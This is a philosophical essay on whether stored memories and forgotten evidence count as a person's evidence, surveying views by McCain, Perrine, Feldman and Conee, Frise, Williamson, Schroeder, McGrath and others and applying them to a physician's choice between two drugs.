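On the wide view, at the other extreme, a person's evidence at a given time is all the information she has stored at that time. Sleepers and distracted people then have plenty of evidence. But Sara's deeply buried memory of a rainy day when she was three also counts as evidence. McCain calls this case Deep Memory and uses it to reject the wide view, as Feldman had done with a similar case. If the memory were part of Sara's evidence, she would be justified in believing that it rained that day. But if someone asked her whether it rained on that date, "yes" would be a guess.

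A defender of the wide view could say that Sara has a justification but can't use it. Justification would then be a poor guide to what she should believe, since no amount of care would lead her to the belief. A better defence is that her impression of having no idea about the weather that day is also evidence, and defeats whatever support the memory provides. Either way, Deep Memory is an extreme case. It is a reason not to count everything in memory as evidence, but a person can agree with McCain about Sara and still think that the physician has as evidence a fact that a colleague's name would bring back.

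### Perrine against the moderate view

McCain wanted a rule that counts what people can easily recall as evidence but leaves out Sara's memory. On his moderate view, a piece of information *p* is available to a person as evidence about *q* if and only if she is either aware of *p* at the time or disposed to bring *p* to mind when she reflects on whether *q* is true.

The rule makes evidence relative to a question. The physician might remember the fact at once if she asked herself whether the two medicines interact, but never think of it if she asked only which drug works better. The fact would then be available as evidence about the first question but not the second. She needs a single body of evidence to calculate the expected value of each drug, so McCain would have to say which question determines it.

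Perrine objects that what comes to mind can be a poor sign of what evidence a person has. He imagines Ray, a racist who is also a leading researcher on child development. Ray has published studies that firmly support one of his beliefs about children of a certain race, and he could summarise them if asked. But when he reflects on that belief, his prejudices come to mind and the studies almost never do. On McCain's rule, his memories of the studies aren't part of his evidence for the belief. Perrine finds this implausible, because a court could sensibly call Ray as an expert witness because of those studies. Ray's belief may still be unjustified, since he bases it on prejudice, but that doesn't remove the studies from his evidence.

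To deal with Ray, Perrine weakens the rule so that information outside a person's current awareness counts as evidence if she has the *ability* to bring it to mind by reflecting on the question. Ray has this ability, whatever he usually thinks of, and Sara lacks it. But the weaker rule gives the wrong result for Hal, whose mental disabilities leave him unable to follow a train of thought. Hal believes that his sister Monique lives in Nashville, and he has often visited her there. If someone asks where she lives, he remembers the visits and answers correctly. At the moment he is thinking about something else, and he can't turn to the question by himself. His memories of Nashville therefore don't count, and an evidentialist who accepts the rule has to deny that Hal knows where his sister lives.

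Perrine then weakens the rule again, so that *p* counts if the person would be able to bring it to mind were something to direct her attention to *q*. A question from someone else is now enough, which resolves Hal's case, and Sara's memory still doesn't count. The physician has the fact as evidence if a nurse's question about interactions would enable her to recall it. Her case is less clear if she has already asked herself the question and failed to recall the fact. She may still be able to recall it, just as a basketball player who misses a free throw is still able to make one.

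Perrine thinks that even this version fails, because some beliefs have nothing else in the person's mind to support them. Emmett, an expert bird watcher, is hiking in mountains where goldfinches aren't known to live. He clearly sees a male goldfinch, recognises it immediately, walks back to camp and takes a nap. He didn't infer that it was a goldfinch from his other beliefs, which make a goldfinch there unlikely. Perrine concludes that Emmett has no evidence for his belief while he sleeps, and that nothing more would come to mind if someone drew his attention to the question. An evidentialist must then deny that the sleeping Emmett knows what he saw. The wide view doesn't help, because it can't add support that isn't stored anywhere.

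An obvious reply to Perrine's example is that Emmett has a visual memory of the bird. Frise defends a similar idea with the case of Buster, who isn't disposed to recall the proposition that he took the bus today but is disposed to relive the ride, including the other passengers, the passing trees and the drone of the engine. Those stored experiences seem to justify Buster in believing that he took the bus. Perrine's example works only if Emmett has kept the belief but forgotten what the bird looked like, which is unlikely after a short nap.

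Perrine's other example is harder to answer in this way, because the person in it has no scene to remember. Sidra, a student, reads in her logic textbook that one may infer "A" from "A and B". She finds this overwhelmingly obvious and goes off to play volleyball. Perrine modelled this example on an earlier one of Moon's, in which Tim, a first-year student, considers for the first time the principle that no proposition is true together with its negation. It seems clearly true to him, he comes to believe it, and he falls asleep.

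Moon uses Tim to argue that evidentialists can't consistently hold four claims that many of them like:

- Every justified belief is based on evidence.
- Only a person's present mental states determine what she is justified in believing now.
- All evidence ultimately comes from conscious experience.
- People have justified beliefs in dreamless sleep.

If Tim's belief is justified while he sleeps, he must have evidence for it, and that evidence must be an experience or derive from one. But he isn't having any experience now, and the second claim rules out his past experience of the principle striking him as obvious.

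Evidentialists can respond by giving up any one of the claims, but each is attractive. Denying that Tim's belief is justified means denying that sleepers know their own names. Exempting unconscious beliefs from the need for evidence has the odd result that a belief could lose its justification merely by becoming conscious. Letting Tim's past experience count means giving up the synchronic view, on which only the present matters. McCain and others have suggested instead that Tim's evidence is his disposition to recollect the principle. Moon and Perrine object that a disposition to have an experience doesn't represent anything as true, so it can't be evidence for anything. Perrine compares it to a disposition to yell, which makes no sound until the person yells.

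Perrine and Moon have found a serious gap in evidentialism as a theory of what justifies every belief, but the gap matters less for the physician's case. Emmett, Sidra and Tim lack further support for something they already believe, whereas the physician has a stored fact that bears on another question. Perrine's final version may still be right about when such a fact counts as evidence.

### The train passenger

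*Internalism Defended* (Feldman and Conee 2001) gives two answers to Goldman. The first keeps the narrow view and distinguishes two senses of "justified". In the most fundamental sense, only present conscious evidence can justify a belief, so stored beliefs are typically not justified. But people can have stored justifications as well as stored beliefs, and a stored belief is *dispositionally* justified if reasons in memory support it. The woman who knows about Lincoln may have such a reason, for instance a memory of her teacher pointing to Illinois on a map.

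Perrine doubts that "know" has a matching pair of senses. People who learn that someone was asleep at noon don't revise or qualify the claim that she knew her address then. He also poses a dilemma. If dispositional knowledge isn't really knowledge, sleepers still know almost nothing. If it is, people know many things without being justified, in the fundamental sense, in believing them, and evidentialists have to give up the principle that knowledge requires such justification.

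Decisions raise another difficulty for the view that "justified" has two senses. The physician's conscious evidence favours drug A, while her conscious and stored evidence together favour drug B. On this view, prescribing drug A is justified in one sense and prescribing drug B in the other, but she can prescribe only one.

Goldman had already objected to an earlier version of the proposal with the case of a train passenger who has woken from a nap but hasn't yet opened his eyes. The passenger isn't justified in believing anything about the details of the landscape outside. Yet if a disposition to have conscious evidence were enough for justification, he would be justified already, because just opening his eyes would give him experiences that justify such beliefs. Harvard University's *Defending Internalism* (2025), a set of lecture notes, roughly defines a belief as dispositionally justified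 if the person would be in conscious states that justified it were she to consider the matter. That definition might count the passenger as justified if he would open his eyes as soon as he wondered what was outside.

Feldman and Conee reply that they never meant to count as evidence every conscious state that a person is disposed to be in. They count certain states she is already in, such as memories of past perceptions, as stored evidence. The passenger has no stored evidence about the landscape, only a potential to acquire evidence, which they regard as crucially different. The same distinction separates a physician who remembers the interaction from one who has never heard of it but has a drug handbook in her pocket. Both could be thinking of the fact within seconds, but only the first has it as evidence.

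Tommaso Piazza preferred to answer Goldman with a distinction modelled on Audi's between dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe. A person has dispositional evidence if it is already in her mind but she isn't considering it. If she would still have to obtain it, she has only a disposition to have evidence. Piazza thought this proposal differed from Feldman and Conee's but fitted their intuitions well. It is a good answer to the train passenger case, but it leaves open how hard dispositional evidence can be to retrieve, so it doesn't settle Sara's case.

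Memory research gives some reason to doubt the distinction. Frise argues in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs* that, because remembering is partly reconstruction, memory mostly keeps only the potential to represent something. If he is right, a person who "has" a memory is a little more like the passenger than Feldman and Conee suppose. But the passenger would get his information from the fields outside, while someone who recalls a fact relies largely on information she took in before, and that difference is enough to distinguish most cases of memory from most cases of looking.

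Feldman and Conee's second answer is simpler, and they suspect that many internalists will prefer it. It drops the two senses of "justified" and treats some stored beliefs and memories as evidence outright. They leave open which ones, and note that internalists can disagree about how easy a stored state must be to retrieve. They also mention that a stored state might provide more justification the more accessible it is. This would avoid a sharp line between the physician and Sara, but it would require saying how quickly the weight decreases as retrieval gets harder. A small weight would be enough in the physician's case, since drug B would already be better if the stored fact moved her probability just 6% of the way from 2% to 30%.

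In a footnote, Feldman and Conee discuss a person whose conscious evidence supports a conscious belief, but whose stored beliefs together imply that it is false. The combination is too complex for her to think of all at once. They list several answers an internalist could give: that only evidence she is now accessing matters, that any combination of stored beliefs can be a defeater, or that a combination counts only if she has noticed its relevance or readily could. They don't choose among these answers, since they want to show only that internalists have some. The physician's defeater is a single simple fact, so complexity is no reason to exclude it. Whether the physician could readily notice its relevance depends on how well she can recall it.

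### A telephone number that needs the right cue

In 2011 Conee and Feldman suggested a more definite rule. Someone who has learned a proposition and not forgotten it is disposed to recollect it, and this disposition gives her some justification for believing it. Frise tests the rule with two people who can't recall their childhood telephone numbers.

In the first case, which Frise adapts from Matthew McGrath, Fargo has forgotten his number but would recall it if someone named the right number and asked whether it was his. McGrath thinks that Fargo isn't justified in believing anything about the number before he hears the question. Frise defends Conee and Feldman by arguing that their rule doesn't apply to Fargo, since he has forgotten the number, and that being disposed to recall something in one special situation isn't the same as being disposed to recall it in general.

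Margo behaves just as Fargo does, but Frise stipulates that her number is still in memory and that she hasn't forgotten it. If Fargo genuinely recalls his number on hearing it, one may wonder how it could have left his memory. By Conee and Feldman's rule, Margo has some justification for believing that her number was the right one. Frise thinks Margo should suspend judgment because, as far as she can tell, she has no idea what the number was.

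One could reply that Margo's apparent inability to recall the number defeats her justification. Frise therefore adds a childhood friend, now a cognitive psychologist, who convinces her that she can recall it. This removes the supposed defeater, but the number still doesn't come to her. Believing any particular number would still be arbitrary, so it seems she was never justified in believing the right one. The addition also weakens the similar defence of the wide view in Sara's case.

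Conee and Feldman could require a stronger disposition than Margo's. Frise objects that nobody has said how strong it must be, and that Margo recalls her number quickly once she gets a suitable prompt. She needs a more specific prompt than most people need for most facts, but he doubts that this makes her disposition weaker, since wrapping a vase in bubble wrap doesn't make it less fragile. Frise may be right about dispositions in general, but the range of prompts is important for someone who has to act. A physician who would remember the interaction in almost any conversation about the drug is much more likely to remember it before prescribing than one who needs to hear a particular colleague's name.

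Margo's friend also suggests how stored information can matter before a person recalls it. If someone reliable told the physician that she had once learned something worrying about drug A, she would have new evidence that the drug was risky, without knowing what the risk was. That evidence might make drug B the better choice, or give her reason to check the handbook.

### Knowledge as evidence

Williamson's view that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows gives simple answers in several of these cases. If sleepers know their names, their evidence includes their names. If Emmett knows that he saw a goldfinch, that fact is part of his evidence even though nothing else in his mind supports it. In *Memory, belief and time*, Weatherson (2020) defends the related idea that people don't always have to infer what happened from how things seem to them now, because facts about the past can be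 evidence that they have retained and can reason from.

An evidentialist who explains knowledge partly in terms of evidence would be going in a circle if she adopted Williamson's view. Williamson avoids this because he doesn't analyse knowledge in terms of anything more basic. But on his view, whether the physician has the fact as evidence depends on whether she still knows it, and in the difficult cases this is no easier to answer. When a name is on the tip of someone's tongue, she may say "I know this" and, a minute later, "I used to know this."

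*About Time* argues that in such a case only the present accessibility of the information matters to what the physician is justified in believing, and that future events are just evidence of how accessible it is now. This is so even if we are tempted to say that she knew it all along if it comes back to her without her relearning it, and that she didn't if it never comes back. Later recall is also limited as evidence, since remembering the interaction tomorrow because she runs into the colleague who warned her doesn't show that she could have recalled it today.

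Williamson's view also excludes false beliefs from a person's evidence, since nobody can know what is false. Suppose the report about the interaction was mistaken, though the physician had good reason to trust it. Her evidence then doesn't include the claim that the drugs interact, even while she is thinking about it. At most, it includes the fact that she read such a report, if she still knows that she did.

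### Schroeder on having reasons

Whether false beliefs can be evidence is central to Mark Schroeder's criticism of the idea of "having" evidence. In *Having reasons*, Schroeder (2007) criticizes what he calls the Factoring Account, the natural view that a person has a reason or a piece of evidence in the way she has an opera ticket. The account splits having a reason into there being a reason and the person's possessing it, just as there is a ticket and it is in her possession. Schroeder points out that "having" often works differently. For example, a man is someone's father because of how he is related to her, not because he is a father independently of her and she possesses him.

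Schroeder's argument starts with Ronnie and Freddie, who both like dancing. There will be dancing at a party tonight, which is a reason for both of them to go. Only Freddie knows about the dancing, so in one sense only he has the reason. The Factoring Account works for this case, but Schroeder also considers Bernie, an example from Bernard Williams. Bernie is holding a glass of petrol that he thinks is the gin and tonic he asked for. He seems to have a reason to take a sip, since it would be strange if he weren't at all inclined to, and if he did, he would be doing it for a reason.

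Schroeder looks for a reason for Bernie to sip that Bernie also possesses. The reason can't be that the glass contains gin and tonic, because it contains petrol. The fact that Bernie *believes* it contains gin and tonic doesn't seem to be a reason to drink petrol either, and a well-informed friend wouldn't list it among the pros. Bernie also needn't be aware that he has this belief, whereas Freddie has his reason only because he is aware of the dancing. Schroeder concludes that there are two different relations. Objective reasons depend on the facts, while subjective reasons depend on how the person takes things to be and can be false.

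A defender of the Factoring Account can say that Bernie only thinks he has a reason to sip, and that his mistake makes his behaviour understandable. A drawback of this reply is that Bernie seems just as sensible as a guest whose glass does contain gin. Similarly, a physician who avoids drug A because of a false but well-supported report seems just as sensible as one whose report is true.

Schroeder's distinction doesn't remove the problem of stored information. In *What Does It Take to 'Have' a Reason?* (2009), Schroeder extends the distinction to evidence and says that subjective evidence must still be in some way within the person's grasp. He arranges accounts of this grasp from liberal to restrictive. The most liberal counts anything that a belief or a perceptual experience presents to her as true, and stricter ones require belief, justified belief or knowledge. These accounts differ on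 how good her attitude towards the information has to be, while the narrow, moderate and wide views differ on how easily she must be able to retrieve it. A complete rule has to specify both.

Schroeder wants to allow for the liberal end of his scale. Feldman required evidence to be acceptable because a person can't improve her position by believing something for no good reason and then drawing conclusions from it. Schroeder suggests that such a belief is part of her evidence, but that her lack of justification for it always defeats it. The physician's choice would usually be the same on either account, because a groundless rumour about drug A wouldn't support choosing drug B, whether the rumour is defeated evidence or not evidence at all.

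### The rules applied to the physician

The table shows, for each rule, whether the physician has the interaction as evidence and which drug her evidence then favours. It assumes that the interaction is real, that she learned of it from a good source, that she is considering whether drug A is safe for this patient, and that she has stored nothing else relevant to that question.

| Rule for having evidence | She would recall the fact at once if asked | She has tried and failed, but a good cue would bring it back | Only years of therapy would bring it back | It is gone from memory |
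|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: what she has in mind now | No; drug A | No; drug A | No; drug A | No; drug A |
| Moderate (McCain): what she is disposed to bring to mind on reflection | Yes; drug B | No, unless the failure was a fluke; drug A | No; drug A | No; drug A |
| Moderate (Perrine's last version): what she could bring to mind if something drew her attention to the question | Yes; drug B | Unclear, since an ability can survive a failure | No; drug A | No; drug A |
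| Recollection (Conee and Feldman, 2011): what she has learned and not forgotten | Yes; drug B | Yes, unless her failure to recall it is a defeater; drug B | Yes, with the same exception; drug B | No; drug A |
| Wide: everything she has stored | Yes; drug B | Yes; drug B | Yes; drug B | No; drug A |
| Knowledge (Williamson): everything she knows | Yes; drug B | Only if she still knows it | Only if she still knows it | No; drug A |

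## Test cases on evidence that has been forgotten

Gilbert Harman (1986) stressed that people rarely keep track of their reasons for what they believe, and pointed out that they can still be highly rational in believing something after forgetting the original evidence. McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, gives his own example. He is more confident that there were three Punic Wars between Rome and Carthage than that it will rain later in the week, even though he has just looked at the forecast and can offer hardly any evidence that there were exactly three wars.

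None of the rules compared so far counts a fact as evidence once it has gone from memory, but a belief can outlast its evidence. Suppose the physician remembers that drug A interacts with her patient's medicine but has forgotten the trial that convinced her, including its finding that the interaction is far more dangerous in people over seventy. We can ask whether she is still justified in believing that the drugs interact, and whether the trial still gives her any reason to worry more about a patient who is eighty. Philosophers have mostly discussed the first question, and someone could say that her belief is justified without thinking that the forgotten trial is still part of her evidence.

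### Sally and the broccoli

Alvin Goldman published the best-known case in 1999. In it, Sally read last year in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is healthy, and she justifiably came to believe it. She still believes it, but she no longer recalls where she learned it and has since come across no evidence for or against it. Goldman thinks that her belief is still justified and that, if it is true, she knows it. He meant this as an objection to internalism, because the good source that seems to justify Sally's belief is no longer part of her mental life.

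Feldman and Conee agree that such cases are common. Stored justifications can't help if Sally's original evidence is irretrievably lost, so they look for a replacement in her present mental life. An internalist who counts only conscious states can point to how vivid her recollection is and how confident she feels. One who also counts stored states can add that Sally has probably heard many times that vegetables are healthy, that her other beliefs are unlikely to count against this one, and that she knows her memory is generally right about this sort of thing. If she had no such background information and no reason to trust her memory, Feldman and Conee doubt that her belief would be justified.

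Sakuragi (2024), in *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence*, objects that common knowledge about vegetables can't be the whole answer, since people remember many things that are much less widely known. In a later, more general version of the vegetable case, Goldman describes a man named Ichabod who formed a justified belief years ago and still holds it but has forgotten all his evidence for it. Goldman doesn't specify what Ichabod believes, so nobody can cite common knowledge about the subject as his evidence. The remaining candidates are Ichabod's sense of remembering and whatever he knows about the reliability of his memory. McGrath doubts that these are always available, because young children have reasonable memory beliefs but may have no beliefs about their own memories, and adults often use a remembered fact in reasoning without any feeling of remembering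 it.

For an adult making a decision, though, general knowledge about her own memory can be enough. Suppose the physician can't recall whether she learned of the interaction from a large trial or from a rival company's salesman. The chance of the interaction would be 30% if her source was the trial and 2% if it was the salesman. If she thinks it 90% likely that her source was the trial, she should put the chance at 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 2% = 27.2%, and drug B is clearly better.

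Goldman then changes the case so that Sally got her belief from the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid he considers unreliable. She has again forgotten her source, and she trusts her memory as much as before. Goldman says her belief is not justified, because she surely doesn't know that broccoli is healthy if a tabloid was her only source.

Feldman and Conee agree that Sally's belief about broccoli isn't knowledge but deny that it is therefore unjustified. A justified belief that is true only by luck isn't knowledge, and philosophers call examples of this Gettier cases. Sally reasonably but wrongly thinks that she learned about broccoli from a reliable source, and her belief is true only by coincidence.

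This reply has the odd consequence that Sally's belief seems to have become justified merely because she forgot where it came from. It was unjustified at first, because she had reason to distrust the tabloid when she read it. Feldman and Conee instead explain the change as the loss of a defeater. Sally is normally careful about her sources, which gives some support to anything she still believes. Her memory of the tabloid defeated that support until she forgot the tabloid. They point out that she would be far less reasonable if she remembered the tabloid and kept the belief anyway.

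They also imagine that Sally believes peas are healthy, which she did learn from the *New York Times*. She has forgotten where she learned either belief, and correctly thinks that she almost always gets beliefs like these from trustworthy sources. On Goldman's view, she is justified in her belief about peas but not in her belief about broccoli. Feldman and Conee reply that it would be completely unreasonable for her to give up one and keep the other. They are right that Sally couldn't work out from anything in her mind which belief to drop. But Goldman could accept this and still say that the beliefs differ in justification in a way she can't detect, just as they differ in whether they are knowledge.

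Sakuragi tries to distinguish the two versions of Sally without appealing to her past. On this account, a sense of remembering is not enough to keep a belief for long. Suppose an old friend's eight-digit telephone number keeps coming to someone's mind, but he can't connect it with anything else he knows. He comes to regard it as random and eventually forgets it. The Sally who read the *New York Times* probably still has the knowledge and habits that led her to good evidence, and they make it easy for her to find more. The Sally who trusted the tabloid is more likely to lose her belief, or else to keep it because of the same bad habits that led her to trust the tabloid. This may well be true of two people who read different things, but it helps less with the peas, because there a single person with a single set of habits holds both beliefs.

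On all these accounts, something other than the newspaper article now supports Sally's belief. Suppose the article also recommended cauliflower, but Sally has forgotten this and has no belief about cauliflower. Her general trust in her memory supports only what she still believes, so the article gives her no reason to buy it.

### Preservationism and Frise's objections

Many philosophers prefer a simpler explanation of why Sally is justified. They hold that when memory preserves a belief, it also preserves the belief's justification. *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory* (Frise 2017) gives a more exact version. If a person forms a justified belief and keeps it in memory until a later time, the belief is then prima facie justified, meaning justified unless she has a defeater for it. According to Frise, this view had gone unchallenged for over forty years.

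On this view, Ichabod and the Sally who read the *New York Times* are justified whether or not they have found a substitute for their lost evidence. The view implies nothing about the Sally who read the tabloid, because her belief wasn't justified to begin with. To reach Goldman's verdict about her, a preservationist has to add that a belief formed without justification stays unjustified, other things being equal. Some philosophers use "preservationism" to include this addition, and many objections to the view are really objections to the addition.

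Preservationism is a diachronic view, on which a person's past mental states can directly affect what she is justified in believing now. Feldman and Conee's replies about Sally fit the synchronic view, because they appeal only to her present mental states. Tyler Burge supports the diachronic view by pointing to long arguments. Someone near the end of a proof relies on earlier steps without still thinking about their grounds, and she would have to start again if memory didn't preserve her justification for those steps. McGrath replies that her justification may have changed. If she proved a step last week and has forgotten how, she will defend it by saying that she proved it last week.

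Preservationism is a principle about beliefs a person has kept. It allows the physician to go on believing that the drugs interact, with the justification the trial gave her, and to draw new conclusions from that belief as from any other. But it doesn't imply that the trial still supports the claim about patients over seventy, which she no longer believes. So even a preservationist can deny that forgotten evidence supports anything beyond the beliefs a person formed because of it and still has.

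Frise raises three problems for preservationism. In the first, Smith formed a justified belief a few weeks ago and has since forgotten all his evidence for it. At noon today a twin comes into existence with the same beliefs, experiences and apparent memories, although all the apparent memories are misleading. If only Smith is justified, two people with the same mental states differ in justification, even though the twin has done nothing wrong. If both are justified, preservationism can't explain why the twin is, since he had no earlier belief whose justification could be preserved. Conee and Feldman's rule about dispositions to recollect could explain both cases. A preservationist might accept that the twin is justified in some other way, but then preservationism is no longer a complete and simple explanation of how stored beliefs are justified.

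Frise's next case tests whether forgotten evidence still affects whether a belief is justified. Years ago Brown learned a fact from a textbook called *United States History*, and she has forgotten both the evidence and where she found it. Today she discovers that the book consists mostly of falsehoods. If she remembered learning the fact from this book, her discovery would undercut her belief, but it is unclear whether it does so now. If it does, Brown loses her justification, while a twin who learned the same fact from a different book keeps hers after making the same discovery, and neither of them realizes that the discovery is relevant. Frise cites studies showing that people remember fairly little about where they learned things, and that what they do remember is often wrong. So people would often lose their justification for beliefs in this way without noticing.

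If the discovery doesn't undercut Brown's belief, she can justifiably keep it, even though nobody could now justifiably form a belief on the same discredited evidence. Frise calls this "grandfathering" and finds the asymmetry troubling. Preservationists could fairly reply that someone who forms a new belief from the book knows what she is relying on, while Brown doesn't. But this reply explains the difference by what each person can now tell, which brings preservationism closer to the synchronic view.

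In a similar example from McGrath, a family friend, Mr X, told you when you were a child that Florence Nightingale pushed for nursing reforms during the Crimean War. You have forgotten who told you, and you now learn that Mr X is unreliable. McGrath thinks this gives you no reason to abandon your belief about Nightingale. If McGrath is right, Mr X's testimony no longer supports the belief, because if it did, learning that Mr X is unreliable ought to matter. Likewise, one plausible conclusion Frise draws from Brown's case is that forgotten justifiers don't justify.

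Frise's third problem concerns Black, who has kept a justified belief but can't recall it when asked. Nothing comes to mind, not even a feeling that he knows the answer. A second man with the same history recalls the answer vividly, and a third recalls it only dimly. The third man seems less justified than the second. But if failing to recall the answer doesn't reduce Black's justification, he is as justified as the second man and therefore more justified than the third, which is hard to believe because the third man at least remembers something.

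A preservationist can instead say that Black's failure gives him some reason to doubt that he is disposed to recall the answer, and so partly defeats his justification. Frise thinks this explanation works only if justification from memory requires a disposition to recall. But Conee and Feldman hold that such a disposition is enough for justification, so it is unclear why we should also appeal to the belief's history. The case is particularly relevant to the physician who asks herself about interactions and recalls nothing. If her failure to recall the warning reduces the support the warning gives her, the effect on her decision depends on how much.

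In *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, Frise reports an objection to preservationism from Laurence BonJour and Thomas Kelly, who think that forgetting excellent evidence should make a person at least somewhat less justified. A preservationist can allow justification to weaken over time. But if it weakens too much, preservationism won't explain how people know so many things after forgetting how they learned them.

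### McGrath's epistemic conservatism

McGrath objects to the stronger version of preservationism, on which a badly formed belief stays unjustified. In his example, you believe that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War. You heard this from your six-year-old son, whose reliability you had good reason to doubt, but you have forgotten the source. The belief is false and you were irrational to form it, but McGrath thinks you are rational to keep it now. Otherwise it would be rational to abandon it, and you can see no more reason to do that than to abandon most of what you know about history. A person who happened to give up exactly the beliefs that are unjustified on this version of preservationism would have to regard her own changes of mind as arbitrary.

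An opponent could say that you are merely blameless for keeping the belief about Hannibal, like someone who commits a fallacy without knowing better. McGrath answers that keeping it makes as much sense from your present perspective as keeping a well-founded belief does. He adds that even if you were only blameless, preservationism wouldn't explain why you were blameless.

He proposes epistemic conservatism, on which a person who believes something is prima facie rational to go on believing it. She doesn't need any remaining evidence for the belief, and it doesn't matter whether she formed it well. On this view, Ichabod and both versions of Sally are prima facie rational to keep their beliefs, and so is a child who has no views about the reliability of her memory.

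The obvious objection is that this makes it too easy to turn a bad belief into a good one. Suppose a gambler sees a run of reds at roulette and concludes that black is now more likely. He had no good reason for this belief before he formed it, and it would be strange if forming it gave him one. McGrath replies that the gambler still has all the materials for a defeater, a reason against the belief, because he remembers his reasoning and could discover by ordinary reflection that it is bad. A person can therefore have a defeater in mind without yet appreciating it. McGrath limits this to defeaters that a person could construct through a simple exercise of normal human abilities. The logician Gottlob Frege accepted an axiom that Bertrand Russell showed to be inconsistent with Frege's other beliefs, but it took brilliance to see this, so Frege was rational to believe the axiom until Russell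 told him.

McGrath's limit helps with the physician who remembers that the patient's medicine slows a liver enzyme but hasn't connected this with drug A. If the connection is simple for someone with her training, it could count against her belief that the drug is safe. But McGrath ties the test to a person's current perspective, and he notes that it is hard to say how accessible a belief must be to belong to that perspective. His test for failing to connect two pieces of information therefore doesn't settle the case where she fails to retrieve one of them.

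Conservatism might also seem to count the same support twice. If someone has good evidence for a conclusion and then comes to believe it, believing it shouldn't make her more confident than the evidence already did. McGrath suggests that holding a belief adds support only when a person lacks special information about her past evidence for it. This restriction makes conservatism mainly a theory about beliefs that have been in memory for a long time. David Christensen objects that conservatism unfairly favours a person's own beliefs over other people's. McGrath replies that conservatism can rest on a presumption, taken from Thomas Reid, that any belief is well formed unless there is reason to think otherwise.

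A twin who has just come into existence is a problem for McGrath's conservatism too. At that moment the twin has no past beliefs, so conservatism can't explain how any of his stored beliefs are justified. A moment later it can, although nothing in his mind has changed. Frise uses this odd result to argue that conservatism doesn't fully explain how stored beliefs are justified.

### Forgotten defeat

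People also forget reasons for doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which you saw what looked like boxes in your basement this morning. Your spouse then tells you that the children have taken them all outside to build a fort, or that the boxes you saw were really in the attic. You forget this conversation but still believe there are boxes in the basement. In another kind of case, you believed there were boxes there without ever having a reason to, and you have since forgotten that you had no reason.

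Forgotten defeat is a problem for more theories than forgotten evidence is. Even reliabilists usually accept that contrary evidence can undo justification, so they too have to explain what happens when a person forgets that evidence. The basic definition of preservationism doesn't settle the case of the boxes you saw, because your belief was justified at first and the definition doesn't specify when a defeater stops undoing justification.

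Feldman and McGrath think that a defeater no longer counts once you have forgotten it. On their view, you still seem to remember seeing the boxes and have no reason left to doubt that they are there, so it would be unreasonable to give up the belief. Other philosophers, including Goldman, Thomas Senor and Alexander Jackson, deny that forgetting can improve a belief. Jackson's slogan is "garbage in, garbage out". Senor argues that if forgetting the evidence for a belief doesn't make it less justified, then forgetting the evidence against it shouldn't make it more justified. Jennifer Lackey replies that the two kinds of forgetting can have different effects. Someone who knows that she is generally careful about what she believes has some support for a belief of uncertain origin, and this support remains when she forgets a defeater.

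The two kinds of case also differ in how your belief could be justified after you forget. If you saw the boxes, you had support for your belief all along, and your spouse's testimony merely defeated it. Senor points out in reply to Lackey that when such a defeater is gone, memory has preserved old support rather than created any. If you never had a reason to believe in the boxes, there is no old support to preserve, so your belief can be justified only by something new, such as your general record as a careful believer, or by the bare fact that you have it.

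In a case McGrath discusses, you have seen your brother-in-law with an unfamiliar woman several times, which isn't enough to justify believing that he is cheating on your sister. You form the belief anyway and quickly take a pill that erases your memories of seeing them together. On McGrath's view, the belief now has support that it lacked before, because you can no longer tell how weak your evidence was. He concedes that this is counterintuitive, but thinks it is less so once we notice that you have lost other things, such as the chance of knowing the truth.

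If you remember that you once had a reason for doubt but have forgotten what it was, you still have a defeater. The physician would also have one if someone told her that she had once learned something worrying about drug A.

Suppose the physician has lost the warning completely and still believes, as she did before she heard it, that drug A is safe. Goldman and Senor can say that her belief is unjustified because she should have given it up when she heard the warning. It doesn't follow that she should now put the chance of an interaction at 30%. To say that, they would have to claim that the lost warning still supports a particular conclusion, as well as making her old belief unjustified. Unless they can show that her evidence supports a chance above about 3.6%, they have no argument that it favours drug B.

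### When every alternative seems wrong

Feldman and McGrath's defence of forgetful believers relies on a general form of argument. Barnett, in *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence*, calls it the Argument from the Impermissibility of Alternatives and sets it out in three steps:

1. The person can't justifiably give up the belief.
2. If she can't justifiably give it up, she can justifiably hold it.
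3. Therefore, she can justifiably hold it.

Barnett thinks the argument works well for testimony. Tamron has every reason to regard Al as an expert meteorologist, but he is actually a crank. Al tells her that it will rain. Tamron would be stubborn to withhold belief when she has no reason to doubt him, and she would be no better off believing that it won't rain. So she seems justified in believing him, not merely excused.

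The second step assumes that when a person considers a question, at least one of the attitudes she could take is permissible, and that she can justifiably take any permissible attitude. A critic could reject the first assumption by saying that people sometimes face dilemmas in which no option is permissible, as some philosophers think they do in ethics. A critic could reject the second by treating justification as a merit that sometimes none of the permissible attitudes has. For example, a person deciding whether to buy a pair of sneakers is permitted to buy them or not, but neither choice would be particularly courageous or witty.

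Barnett then applies the argument to Kim, who recently came to believe something through fallacious reasoning. Kim remembers the reasoning and has no other grounds for the belief, but he isn't thinking about it now. If someone who reasoned well is still justified while thinking of something else, an internalist who counts only conscious states has to say that Kim is justified too. Barnett finds this hard to accept, because a badly grounded belief doesn't become justified whenever the person's attention wanders. McGrath can agree, provided that Kim's current perspective includes the stored reasoning, since Kim would then have the materials for a defeater.

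Brian Weatherson has defended the first step of the argument in cases like Kim's. As Barnett reports it, Weatherson argues that Kim can't rationally reopen the question, because Kim isn't aware of anything wrong with his answer. Since Kim can't revise his belief without reopening the question, Weatherson concludes that he can't rationally revise it. Weatherson doesn't conclude that the belief is justified, because he rejects the assumption that Kim must have some permissible option.

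Weatherson gives a parallel case about action. Ned has decided to buy a wooden bed, although his evidence makes it clear that he would like a metal one much better. The wooden bed shop is five miles east, the metal bed shop is five miles west, and Ned is driving east. He has made up his mind and has no apparent reason to think about it again. Weatherson concludes that Ned can't rationally turn around.

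Barnett accepts that Kim and Ned may be unable to reopen their questions rationally, but denies that Weatherson's conclusion follows. It would follow only if a person could never rationally do something that requires her to do something else irrationally. This is true of a mathematician who can prove a theorem only by first proving a lemma, because her reasons for believing the theorem include her reasons for believing the lemma. But it is false when the earlier step is only a precondition. Sofia, for example, irrationally spends too long on an unpromising queen sacrifice in a game of chess, and discovers that it forces mate in five moves. She is still entirely rational to make the sacrifice. Similarly, Kim can rationally revise his belief even if he would have to reopen the question irrationally first.

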